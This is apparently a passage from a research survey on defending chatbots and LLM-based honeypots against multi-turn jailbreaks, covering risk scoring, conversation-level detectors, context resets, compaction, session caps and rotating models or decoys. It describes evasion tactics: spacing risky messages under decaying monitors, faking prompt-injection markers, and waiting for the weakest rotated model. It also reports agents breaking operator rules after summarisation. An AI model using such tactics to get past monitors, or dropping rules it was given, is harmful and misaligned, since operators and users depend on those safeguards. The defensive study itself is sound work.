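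A simple approach is to give each message a risk score and add the scores up. Suppose an attacker's messages score 0.3 each, an honest user's score 0.05, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 2. The attacker triggers it at the seventh message, but the honest user also triggers it at the fortieth. To prevent this false alarm, the software can multiply the running total by 0.9 before adding each new score. The honest user's total then never exceeds 0.5, and the attacker triggers the alarm at the eleventh message.

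An attacker can exploit the fading by repeatedly sending one risky message followed by four harmless ones that score zero. Their total then never rises above about 0.73, whereas without the fading it would trigger the alarm at turn 31. These numbers are illustrative, but any rule that gives old messages less weight lets a patient attacker space out risky messages. HoneyTrap has a model re-estimate the threat at each turn instead of using a fixed sum.

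The software could also check for repeated pursuit of one goal. It could store the topic of each request the defender refuses, then send a reviewer any later draft that answers a request on the same topic, however harmless the latest message looks. This treats giving in as a contradiction between an answer and an earlier refusal. The check would suit Salmani and Lewis's experiments, where the simulated user's objective never changed. But honest people also repeat a question after an unhelpful answer, and a defender is sometimes right to answer once the user has explained why they are asking.

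### Error rates of conversation-level detectors

The clearest evidence that context helps comes from *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), which tests a detector called JDPI on multi-turn conversations replayed message by message. A conversation counted as flagged if any turn triggered an alarm.

| What JDPI saw at each turn | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
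|---|---|---|
| The current message only | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All the user's messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% |

The percentages imply a test set of 142 attacks and 82 harmless conversations, so the 22% is 18 of the 82 harmless conversations, and the true rate could be from about 14% to 32%. Most of the improvement was a drop in false alarms. A message that looks suspicious alone may look innocent when read with the earlier ones. Another classifier in the same test flagged every conversation, harmful or not.

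Even a 22% false-positive rate is too high for many uses. If one conversation in 1,000 on a public chatbot were an attack, JDPI would flag about 220 honest conversations for each attack. That might be acceptable if flagged conversations were only reviewed by a more careful model, but not if the defender responded to a flag by giving false answers.

Flagging a conversation after any single alarm also makes honest users more likely to be wrongly flagged in long conversations. If a detector had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, 45% of harmless conversations with 30 messages would trigger an alarm. Small chances add up over many messages, just as they do for an attacker who keeps trying.

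More context can make a detector less accurate. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) extends GradSafe, which checks whether a prompt would push a model's internal settings in a direction typical of unsafe prompts. The extended version scores groups of consecutive user messages and uses the highest score for the conversation. When the harmless conversations were synthetic, it scored a randomly chosen human-written jailbreak above a randomly chosen harmless conversation 98% of the time. With realistic harmless conversations, scoring one message at a time worked better than scoring longer groups or the accumulated conversation.

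The two results don't necessarily conflict, since JDPI and GradSafe use different signals and were tested on different conversations. But the GradSafe result is a reason for caution about detectors tested only on artificial harmless chat. The paper recommends alarm thresholds that depend on text length. One reason is that a long conversation contains more groups of messages, so its highest score tends to be higher even if nothing is wrong.

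Thresholds have a large effect on the results. *THRD* (2026) presents a defence that scores the risk at each turn. At its lowest threshold, 1.0, the defence missed fewer than 3% of attacks but refused nearly all harmless requests. At 2.0, it refused fewer than 20% of them. Raising the threshold can only let more attacks through, so the 3% figure cannot be assumed to hold at 2.0. The false refusals were measured on single harmless requests, not long conversations.

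Judging whole conversations also requires processing more text than judging single messages. If a user sends 50 messages of 100 tokens each, a detector that reads each message once processes 5,000 tokens, while one that rereads all the user's messages so far at every turn processes 127,500, about 25 times as many. Providers may charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and an operator can save money by running the full check only every few turns. An attacker could use the turns between checks, so a lightweight filter on every answer is still necessary.

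## Clearing the conversation and starting again

Even after a monitor detects that a conversation has gone wrong, the text that led the model astray is still in its context. The operator's software can remove some or all of that text, either when the monitor flags a problem or on a fixed schedule.

### What the model still sees

| Method | What the model still sees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
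| Full reset | The operator's instructions and the newest message | Every earlier turn, including its own refusals and inventions |
| Partial deletion | The instructions and some turns, usually the latest | The oldest turns, or one type of content |
| Summary of old turns | The instructions, a summary and often the last few turns | The original wording, and anything the summary omits |
| Restating the rules | Everything, with the rules repeated near the end | Nothing |
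| Cap on session length | Every turn up to the limit, then only the instructions | Everything, once the user starts again |

A full reset doesn't have to be visible, because the screen can keep showing a conversation that the model no longer receives. Honest users will still notice when they refer to something from five minutes ago and the chatbot replies without that context.

Partial deletion is common in software for building AI agents. *Conversation Management*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents toolkit, lists three built-in options: keep a fixed number of recent messages (the default), summarise the older ones, or leave the history alone. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces old tool results, such as the contents of files the model has read, with placeholders. By default it deletes nothing that a user typed, so it would do little against an attacker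 who wears a chatbot down by arguing.

### How much resets could help

Suppose a defender's first reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and the risk rises by one percentage point with each reply. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in 20 is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.80), or 90%.

A full reset after every five replies returns the risk of an unsafe next reply to 1%. The defender gets through each of the session's four blocks safely with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.858. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in the session falls to 1 − 0.858⁴, or 46%. If every reply starts fresh, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

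| Full reset | At least one unsafe reply in 20 | Replies needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | About 20 |
| Every ten replies | 68% | About 40 |
| Every five replies | 46% | About 75 |
| Every reply | 18% | About 230 |

The remaining 18% comes from the attacker's repeated chances, which resets can't remove. Resets make the attacker work longer, but an attacker who keeps going will still succeed.

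These illustrative figures probably overstate the benefit of resets. The models that Salmani and Lewis tested were only about half as likely to answer safely at the sixth reply as at the first, so a reset after every five would come late. The calculation also assumes that a reset undoes the whole rise in risk. If each reset undid only half of the rise so far, the 46% would become 69%.

### ERGO: resetting when the model becomes uncertain

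A fixed schedule interrupts conversations that are going well. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, reset the context only when the model's uncertainty jumps. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token. The *entropy* of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold since the previous reply, the software carries out a reset:

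1. The model receives all the user's messages so far and rewrites them as one clear prompt.
2. A new instance of the model, with no history, answers that prompt.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

The threshold ranges from 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o. Khalid and colleagues chose each model's threshold using about 80 examples from a dataset of school maths problems.

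Khalid and colleagues tested ERGO on five kinds of task: writing code, querying a database, calling software functions, captioning a table and solving maths problems. The simulated user gave the instructions one piece at a time, which makes models perform much worse than when they get everything at once. GPT-4o averaged 79.2 out of 100 with the full instructions, 51.4 with piecemeal instructions, and 75.6 with piecemeal instructions and ERGO. Across five models, ERGO raised average performance on piecemeal instructions by 56.6%. The researchers took the scores without resets from an earlier study instead of rerunning those tests, so small differences may not be reliable.

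In a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B, ERGO did better than resetting at random or after every five pieces of instruction. On the database task, it gained 40 points, compared with 26 for the fixed schedule. But it also reset 96 times, compared with 44, which may explain part of its advantage. On the function-calling task, it did better than both alternatives with fewer resets. Each reset requires two extra model calls.

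Khalid and colleagues built ERGO to improve performance and did not test it against attacks. Its uncertainty trigger may miss them, because a model can give in without being uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that by the end of a gradual attack, a model can represent its own harmful answer as benign, so it might write that answer with confidence.

The rewriting step could also help either the defender or the attacker. Combining an attacker's scattered requests into one prompt might make the aim obvious enough for the model to refuse. But the rewritten prompt keeps the user's goal and removes ambiguity, which could help the attack succeed, and *M2S* describes a method for turning multi-turn jailbreaks into single-prompt ones.

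### Resets under attack

The closest test of a full reset against an attack comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They built a multi-turn attack to study how refusals fail, then removed its components one by one. Against Llama-3-8B, the full attack got forbidden answers to 94% of a standard set of requests. Removing the conversation history, so that the model treated every turn as the first, lowered the success rate by 25.5%, to about 70%.

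The conversation history helped the attacker more than any other component, but the attack still worked most of the time without it. Each message still carried the attacker's invented role and softened wording, and the attacker had up to seven turns. A reset clears what has built up over the session, but it doesn't stop the attacker from sending a persuasive message again.

Li and colleagues also changed the history while keeping the final request the same. The model complied less often when they shortened the history, shuffled it, or inserted a refusal, especially if the refusal came late. Refusals in the history therefore protect the defender, and a full reset deletes them along with the concessions. Software could instead delete only the concessions, but Li and colleagues did not test this as a defence.

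In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of a conversation an attacker has to rebuild. They took successful attacks of up to five turns, dropped the earliest messages and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation. On average, the last half or so of the messages got as far as the full attack. The dropped messages may still have been necessary for finding the later ones, so a reset sets the attacker back most while they are still searching.

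Deleting part of a conversation can help an attacker. Wei and colleagues gave failed attacks five more turns against six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With one attack program, the average success rate rose by 8.8 points when the attack continued from its full history, and by 17.4 points when it went back to its most promising point and kept only the messages needed to get there. A defender that drops old turns by age would probably help the attacker less, because it wouldn't choose which turns to drop to suit the attack. But it could still remove failed attempts that had been holding the attack back.

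Resets also discard evidence of an attack. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to look for signs of manipulation across the whole conversation before each reply, then to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the undefended model. If the software cleared the context every five replies, a defender like this could never examine more than five turns. A separate monitor avoids this problem if it reads the complete log while the protected model receives the shortened text. Anthropic's context editing already makes this possible, because the developer's software keeps the full history and sends the model an edited version.

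### Summaries that carry the attack forward

Most AI agents that work for hours on one task summarise their context when it fills up, which developers call *compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure. When the token count passes a threshold, the software asks a model to summarise the whole conversation, then replaces the history with the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI among those that do this.

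These summaries are meant to help a model continue a task. Codex CLI's instruction, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), asks for progress, "key decisions made", any constraints and the next steps. A note then tells the next model to "build on the work that has already been done". A template in *CompactionRL* (2026) puts the user's "Primary Request and Intent" first.

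In an attack, the defender should not carry forward the user's intent or the progress towards it. Suppose an attacker claims to be a safety inspector, meets two refusals, and then gets the model to agree to a general outline of a forbidden procedure. A task-focused summary might read, "The user is a safety inspector. We agreed on an outline. Next step: add the missing details." This summary presents the attacker's claim as fact and the forbidden request as unfinished work, and it omits the two refusals because they were not progress. A model that starts from it is worse off than one that starts from nothing, and possibly worse off than one that still has the full conversation.

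There appear to be no published tests of this effect on jailbreaks, but *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured a related loss. Chen gave agents running on seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request to break the rule. No model broke it with the full history in its context. After the history was summarised once, the models broke the rule 30% of the time. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it omitted it.

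DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules more often after a summary (59%) than when it had never received them (37%). Chen suggests that the summary dropped the rule and made the pending task seem normal, which would be the same effect as in the inspector example. However, each figure comes from only 27 runs, so the gap could be chance.

There was no loss for rules in the operator's instructions, which the software did not summarise. Violations also rose much less for actions that models are trained to refuse (6 points) than for rules specific to one organisation (50 points). A public chatbot's ban on weapon recipes should therefore survive summarising better than a rule that the operator supplied in the middle of a session.

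Chen put the rules back, word for word, after each summary. This returned violations to 0% and took about 47 tokens. The result is good evidence for restating rules that the model has lost, but a worn-down chatbot usually still has its rules in its context. Repeating them may strengthen their influence, but it leaves the attacker's arguments in the context too.

The violation rate also depends on which model writes the summary. In a test with three models, violations stayed at 7–13% whenever GLM-5.1 wrote it, whichever model then acted on it. When DeepSeek wrote it, they ranged from 33% to 93%. An operator could therefore have a separate model write the summary, with instructions to list refused requests and to record the user's claims as claims.

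### Caps on session length

In 2023, soon after launching its AI chatbot in the Bing search engine, Microsoft introduced an early public example of a session cap, limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge*, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and that the context needed to be cleared after each one. Microsoft had written in an earlier post, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could provoke the chatbot into replies that did not fit its intended tone.

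Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), Microsoft still raised the cap to six turns, then 15, and by 25 March to 20, beyond the length at which it had reported problems. Microsoft said it wanted to prevent confusion and keep the right tone, and it published no figures on whether refusals lasted better under the cap.

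Current products tend to allow long conversations. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists chat windows of up to a million tokens, enough for about 1,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. For paying users who have turned on code execution, the software summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, so most conversations can continue indefinitely. This frees up space, but it happens far too late to prevent the early loss of safety that Salmani and Lewis measured.

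### Ending the session

Ending the session is the most drastic reset. The defender stops answering, and the user has to start again from nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes how the company gave two models this ability in its consumer chat product in August 2025. The models may use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks them to. They are told not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, though it says the feature also matters for safeguards.

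Ending a conversation does not stop an attacker from starting a new one. Anthropic lets users do so immediately, and they can also edit an earlier message to continue the ended conversation in a new branch. That branch may keep much of the history that had weakened the model.

A new session still sets the attacker back if it starts without that history. In the worked example, a cap of five replies per session raises the number of replies needed for a 90% chance of success from about 20 to about 75, or 15 sessions. This might discourage a person, but a program can open 15 sessions in minutes. A daily limit helps more, though Microsoft's original limit of 50 turns a day would still allow ten sessions of five, with a 78% chance of at least one unsafe reply per day at the example's rates. An attacker with several accounts could run more sessions.

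Ending a session works best when the operator also makes it harder to start a new one or carries suspicion over to later sessions. For example, the software could count each account's refused requests and send later conversations from accounts with many refusals to a stricter filter. Honest users whom the detector had flagged by mistake would also face the stricter filter.

### The false story after a reset

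Resets suit a defender that only has to refuse, but one that invents details needs the history to stay consistent. ERGO's reset keeps the user's messages and drops the model's replies, which Khalid and colleagues acknowledge can lose important context in open-ended conversations. If a decoy has no separate state record, its invented facts exist only in those replies.

Suppose a decoy server shows the attacker a 2 GB backup file at turn 4. The attacker then spends several turns trying to talk the model out of its role, and at turn 20 the software clears the context. The model is now as firm in its role as it was at the start, but it has no record of the backup. If the attacker lists the folder again at turn 30, the file may have a different size or be missing, which would contradict the first listing.

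A state record removes most of this conflict. After the reset, the software gives the model the operator's instructions, the new command and the recorded files, including the backup. It leaves out the attacker's earlier arguments.

However, the record must not bring the attacker's arguments back. An attacker on a decoy server can create a file and write anything in it, including an argument that the model should drop its role. The record has to keep the file's contents because the attacker may open it again. If the software includes that text in the model's prompt, the argument returns after every reset. Fixed code can avoid this by printing the stored file without passing it through the model.

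To avoid contradicting itself, a chatbot that misdirects attackers also needs a record of the false answers it has given. Those answers are written to look like compliance with forbidden requests, so a freshly reset model that receives them may treat them as earlier concessions and make more. It would be safer to have a separate model write the fake answers, as ProAct does. The model that decides whether to refuse could then be reset as often as the operator likes, while the other keeps the record.

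## Changing the model, persona or decoy

A reset clears the context, but an attacker who starts again faces the same defender, so a message that worked yesterday will probably work today. Rotation changes the defender's model, instructions, persona or decoy. On a decoy, the operator can also change the *planted credentials*, fake passwords and keys that an intruder is supposed to find and try. The operator can make these changes during a session, between sessions or on a schedule.

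Changing the model, persona or decoy is meant to make what the attacker has gained useless. An attacker gains knowledge, such as a prompt that gets past this particular model, and builds up pressure through the arguments and concessions in the context. Switching models does little about the pressure unless the software also clears the context. A new model that receives the old transcript would probably have most of the same problem because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found, a gradual attack works through the text in the context. If the software does clear the context, rotation can also make the attacker's knowledge useless.

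### Markers that change with every request

Network defenders call this idea *moving-target defence*. In language models, researchers have mostly used it against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model should only process, such as an article to summarise. A common protection places markers around the outside text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can fake the closing one, so that the model takes what follows as the operator's words.

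Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, had the software choose a pair of markers at random from a list for each request. They also calculated how well this works against an attacker who knows the whole list. With *n* pairs, the attacker guesses the right one with probability 1/*n*, which they assume always succeeds. A wrong guess still succeeds with some probability *p*, because the model sometimes obeys the injected text anyway. The total is

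1/*n* + (*n* − 1)/*n* × *p*

With 100 pairs and *p* at 5%, an attack succeeds 5.95% of the time, and about one percentage point of that comes from guessing the markers. Even an endless list of pairs would leave the other 5%, so an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 95% for the list of 100. The formula also assumes only one guess per message, so it may underestimate the attacker's chances.

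In their experiments, 1,200 known attacks and variants succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. These attacks were not written to guess the markers, so the success rate for an informed attacker has only been calculated, not measured.

If the model reveals a marker from a fixed list, that marker stays useful to an attacker. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generated a new random pair of markers for every request. When an attack told the model to repeat its markers, the model did so every time, whether they were newly generated or from a fixed list, but a newly generated marker is useless in the next request.

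The effect on attack success was less clear. On Llama 3.3, one disguised injection succeeded 88% of the time against the fixed list of markers and 38% against fresh ones. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be chance. It is odd that hiding the markers helped so much on Llama, because the attacks were fixed templates that made no use of the list. The fresh markers may have worked better because they were all long and labelled BEGIN or END, which Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues had found to be the strongest type. If so, an operator could get much of the gain from one good marker design without changing it.

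### Random settings and several models

Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) also used rotation against jailbreaks. In *FlexLLM*, they varied the wording of the operator's instructions and the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word. They tested five small open-weight models against four attacks. On Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, average attack success fell from 33% to 15%. The attacks never succeeded on two of the other models even without a defence, so those tests can't show whether the defence works.

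A comparison within the same paper suggests that careful selection of settings and prompts accounted for most of the benefit, and that variation itself did little. When the software chose settings at random for each run, the four attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average against Dolphin, compared with 51% with one fixed setting. The full method, which first tested many settings and prompts and then favoured some of them, reduced the rate to about 15%. As printed, the algorithm makes settings that led to refusals less likely to be chosen, which is the opposite of what a defender would want and presumably an error in the description. The paper also reports inconsistent results for an attack called DeepInception against the full method on Dolphin, with a success rate of 0% in one table and 32% in another.

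Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) rotated whole models in *Jailbreaker in Jail*. Their system collects answers from several chatbots, uses another model to remove the unsafe and unhelpful ones, and picks at random from the rest. Attack success fell from 37.5% to zero. The filter would lower the rate even with a single chatbot, so this result cannot be credited to rotation alone.

All four of these studies used attacks that did not adapt to the rotation. *FlexLLM* assumes an attacker who has no access to the target and prepares prompts on another model. Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are flawed in general, because real attackers change their strategy to counter the defence. This flaw is especially serious for rotation, because its whole purpose is to defeat attackers who adapt.

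### The weakest member

Rotating between defenders lets the attacker reach the weak ones. Suppose three models comply with a single request 1%, 2% and 10% of the time, and the software picks one at random for each turn. The average is 4.3%, so the chance of at least one success in 30 turns is 74%. With the strongest model throughout, it would be 26%.

Choosing instructions at random can also work less well than always using the best wording. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues tried five wordings of the operator's rules on GPT-3.5, and attacks succeeded between 21% and 95% of the time, depending on the wording. If they had chosen among the five at random, attacks would have succeeded about 47% of the time on average, more than twice the rate for the best wording. They used the best one for their main tests.

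Rotation helps the defender only if the attacker loses more at each change than the defender loses by using weaker members. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on what the attacker loses. The researchers tuned attack prompts against each of several defences, then tried every set of prompts on every defence. With one defence excluded, a separate guard model that was hardly ever beaten, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the defence they were tuned on and 69.5% against the others. An attacker moved to a different defence would therefore have lost about two percentage points.

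The paper attributes these results to weak defences that almost any prompt could beat, although such results usually count as evidence that attacks transfer from one defence to another. Either way, rotating among these defences would not have helped. Running the guard model on every request would have protected the system far better than using it only occasionally. The figures come from a single run of the experiment, and better defences might differ more in which attacks beat them.

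*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacking AI agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The agent extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking at most ten rounds for Gemini and GPT-5.4 and longer for Claude. A defender rotating among these three would have used a quickly broken model for about two-thirds of its turns. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret more easily than it can recognise a weapon recipe, so the result may not carry over to other forbidden content. Still, the operator should keep the best filter running permanently and rotate only what is behind it.

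### HydraPoT: three responders behind one server

*HydraPoT*, the most detailed study of switching in a decoy, changes responders for a different reason, to save money. Its single fake SSH server combines Cowrie, which answers with fixed code; a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the operator's own computer; and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a larger model that the operator pays for by use.

For each command, the software:

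1. scores how much the command would change a real system, from 0 to 4, on the scale that HoneyGPT introduced;
2. picks a responder according to a policy that the operator sets;
3. gives a language model the instructions, the shared dictionary of files, users and services, and the new command (Cowrie gets only the command);
4. updates the dictionary from the command and the reply, then sends the reply to the attacker.

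In the developers' case study, Cowrie handled commands that only read information and did not depend on earlier changes. Of the remaining commands, the local model handled those scored 0 to 2 and the paid model handled those scored 3 or 4. The developers replayed 2,179 commands from 109 recorded attacks and compared the replies with those of a real Ubuntu machine. The similarity score in the table measures how alike two texts are, with 1 meaning identical wording.

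| Responder | Similarity to the real output | Identical to the real output | Cost of 2,179 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie only | 0.574 | 25% | Almost nothing |
| Local model only | 0.594 | 23% | $0.02 |
| Paid model only | 0.699 | 31% | $1.98 |
| All three, with routing | 0.662 | 29% | $0.54 |

The paid model received 531 of the commands and processed 72.6% fewer tokens than when it answered all of them. The combination was better than Cowrie or the local model alone and came within 8% of the paid model on all six text measures. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the combination's realism 0.25 points lower than the paid model's on a scale from 1 to 5. The routing and the dictionary added 2–5% to the running time.

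The saving is small in absolute terms. The developers estimate that 1,000 commands a day would cost about $91 a year with routing and $332 without it. An operator who wants to study one careful intruder might prefer to pay the extra $241 and avoid switching.

With the shared dictionary, the second answer was correct in all 29 pairs of dependent commands. Without it, the local model's second answer was correct 79.3% of the time when Cowrie had handled the first command and 14.9% when the paid model had. The local model should have had no information about the first command in either case, and the paper does not explain the difference, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

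The system could also have a true failure rate of up to about 10% and still score perfectly on 29 pairs. Each pair tests one change and one answer that depends on it, but the recorded sessions averaged 20 commands, with many possible links between them. The developers have not yet tested the system on human attackers or on the open internet.

### Visible seams

A *seam* is any difference that shows when the defender changes. *HydraPoT* has one between Cowrie and the language models, because the version of Cowrie that the developers used cannot read the shared dictionary. Suppose an attacker lists a folder and Cowrie shows a 2 GB backup file. Listing a folder scores 0, so the software stores nothing. The attacker then tries to copy the file. The local model handles that command, but it has no record of the backup and may report that the file doesn't exist. The operator could prevent this by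 loading Cowrie's whole file system into the dictionary before the session starts.

Response times can also reveal when a decoy switches to a language model. Cowrie answers almost at once, but a language model often takes several seconds. On a real machine, changing a file's permissions takes about as long as printing the user's name. If a decoy takes five seconds for one and almost no time for the other, the attacker can tell which requests go to a language model. The software can hide the difference by delaying the fast replies, but this makes the whole server slow.

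A change of chatbot or persona can show in style and knowledge. Two models may differ in spelling, sentence length and willingness to joke, and one may know of an event missing from the other's training data. Instructions can even out the style somewhat, and a supplied biography keeps the persona's basic facts the same, but an attacker who asks the same general question before and after a change may still get noticeably different answers.

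A noticeable switch between models also hurts a defender that only refuses, because it shows the attacker which model is answering. The attacker can then save the real request until the weak model comes up. With routing like *HydraPoT*'s, the attacker does not have to wait, because the type of command determines the responder.

### Attackers who visit twice

Rotating between sessions keeps each session consistent, but a returning attacker can notice what has changed since the last visit. *HydraPoT* starts a new dictionary with every session, so files the attacker created earlier are gone. If the operator has also changed the decoy's contents, the machine at that address has different users and a different history. Companies do reinstall servers, but rarely every day, so daily changes may make an attacker suspicious.

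A better rule is to rotate by attacker. Each new visitor gets a fresh decoy, and anyone the software recognises gets the one they saw before, restored from a state record kept for that attacker. Recognition is unreliable, as Cantelli-Forti and colleagues acknowledge, so some returning attackers will still get an unfamiliar decoy. If the operator has spare addresses, it is safer to retire the old decoy and open the new one at a different address.

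Planted credentials are easier to change than a whole machine. If every visitor gets a different fake password, the operator can trace a later login attempt to the session where that password was shown, even when the attempt comes from a new address. Each visitor has to keep seeing the same password, since a configuration file that shows a new one at each reading is an obvious fake. The password should still trigger an alarm after the operator stops displaying it, because an attacker may not try it until weeks later.

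If each visitor gets a unique password, two attackers who compare notes will find that the same account on the same server has two passwords. Using a different account name in each visitor's copy makes the contradiction less direct, but the lists of users then need to differ too.

### Choosing a schedule

Nobody appears to have compared rotation schedules in an experiment. The table sets out what the mechanisms above imply for each type of defender.

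| When the defender changes | Defender that refuses | Defender that deceives |
|---|---|---|
| At every turn | Useful only if the software also clears the context; the attacker meets the weakest member within a few turns | Needs a complete state record, and every turn can show a seam |
| After an alarm | Removes pressure when it is high, if the software clears the context too | The change comes just when the attacker is checking for inconsistencies |
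| Between sessions | Cheap, and may spoil a prompt that worked before | Suits new visitors; returning ones should get the old decoy |
| On a fixed date | Limits how long a working prompt lasts, but the attacker can wait | Believable if it looks like maintenance |

If a defender that relies on refusals switches models on a predictable schedule, an attacker can wait for a weak one. With four models rotating weekly and one of them weak, the wait is at most three weeks. Choosing a model at random for each session hardly helps against an automated attacker, which would reach the weak model in four sessions on average. The operator should remove the weak model before working on the schedule.

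Changes made in response to attacks have a clearer purpose, because they target something that has worked or nearly worked. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a design in which the model stays the same, but software turns each jailbreak attempt it observes into a safety rule and adds the rule to a memory that guides later answers. The memory starts empty, so the first attacker to use a trick faces no rule against it, and the software never writes a rule for a trick it doesn't detect.

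A deceiving defender gains less from changes during a session, because it relies mainly on a consistent story. If the operator must switch models partway through, to cut costs or because the current one has stopped responding, the new model should write the replies while the name, files and passwords stay the same.
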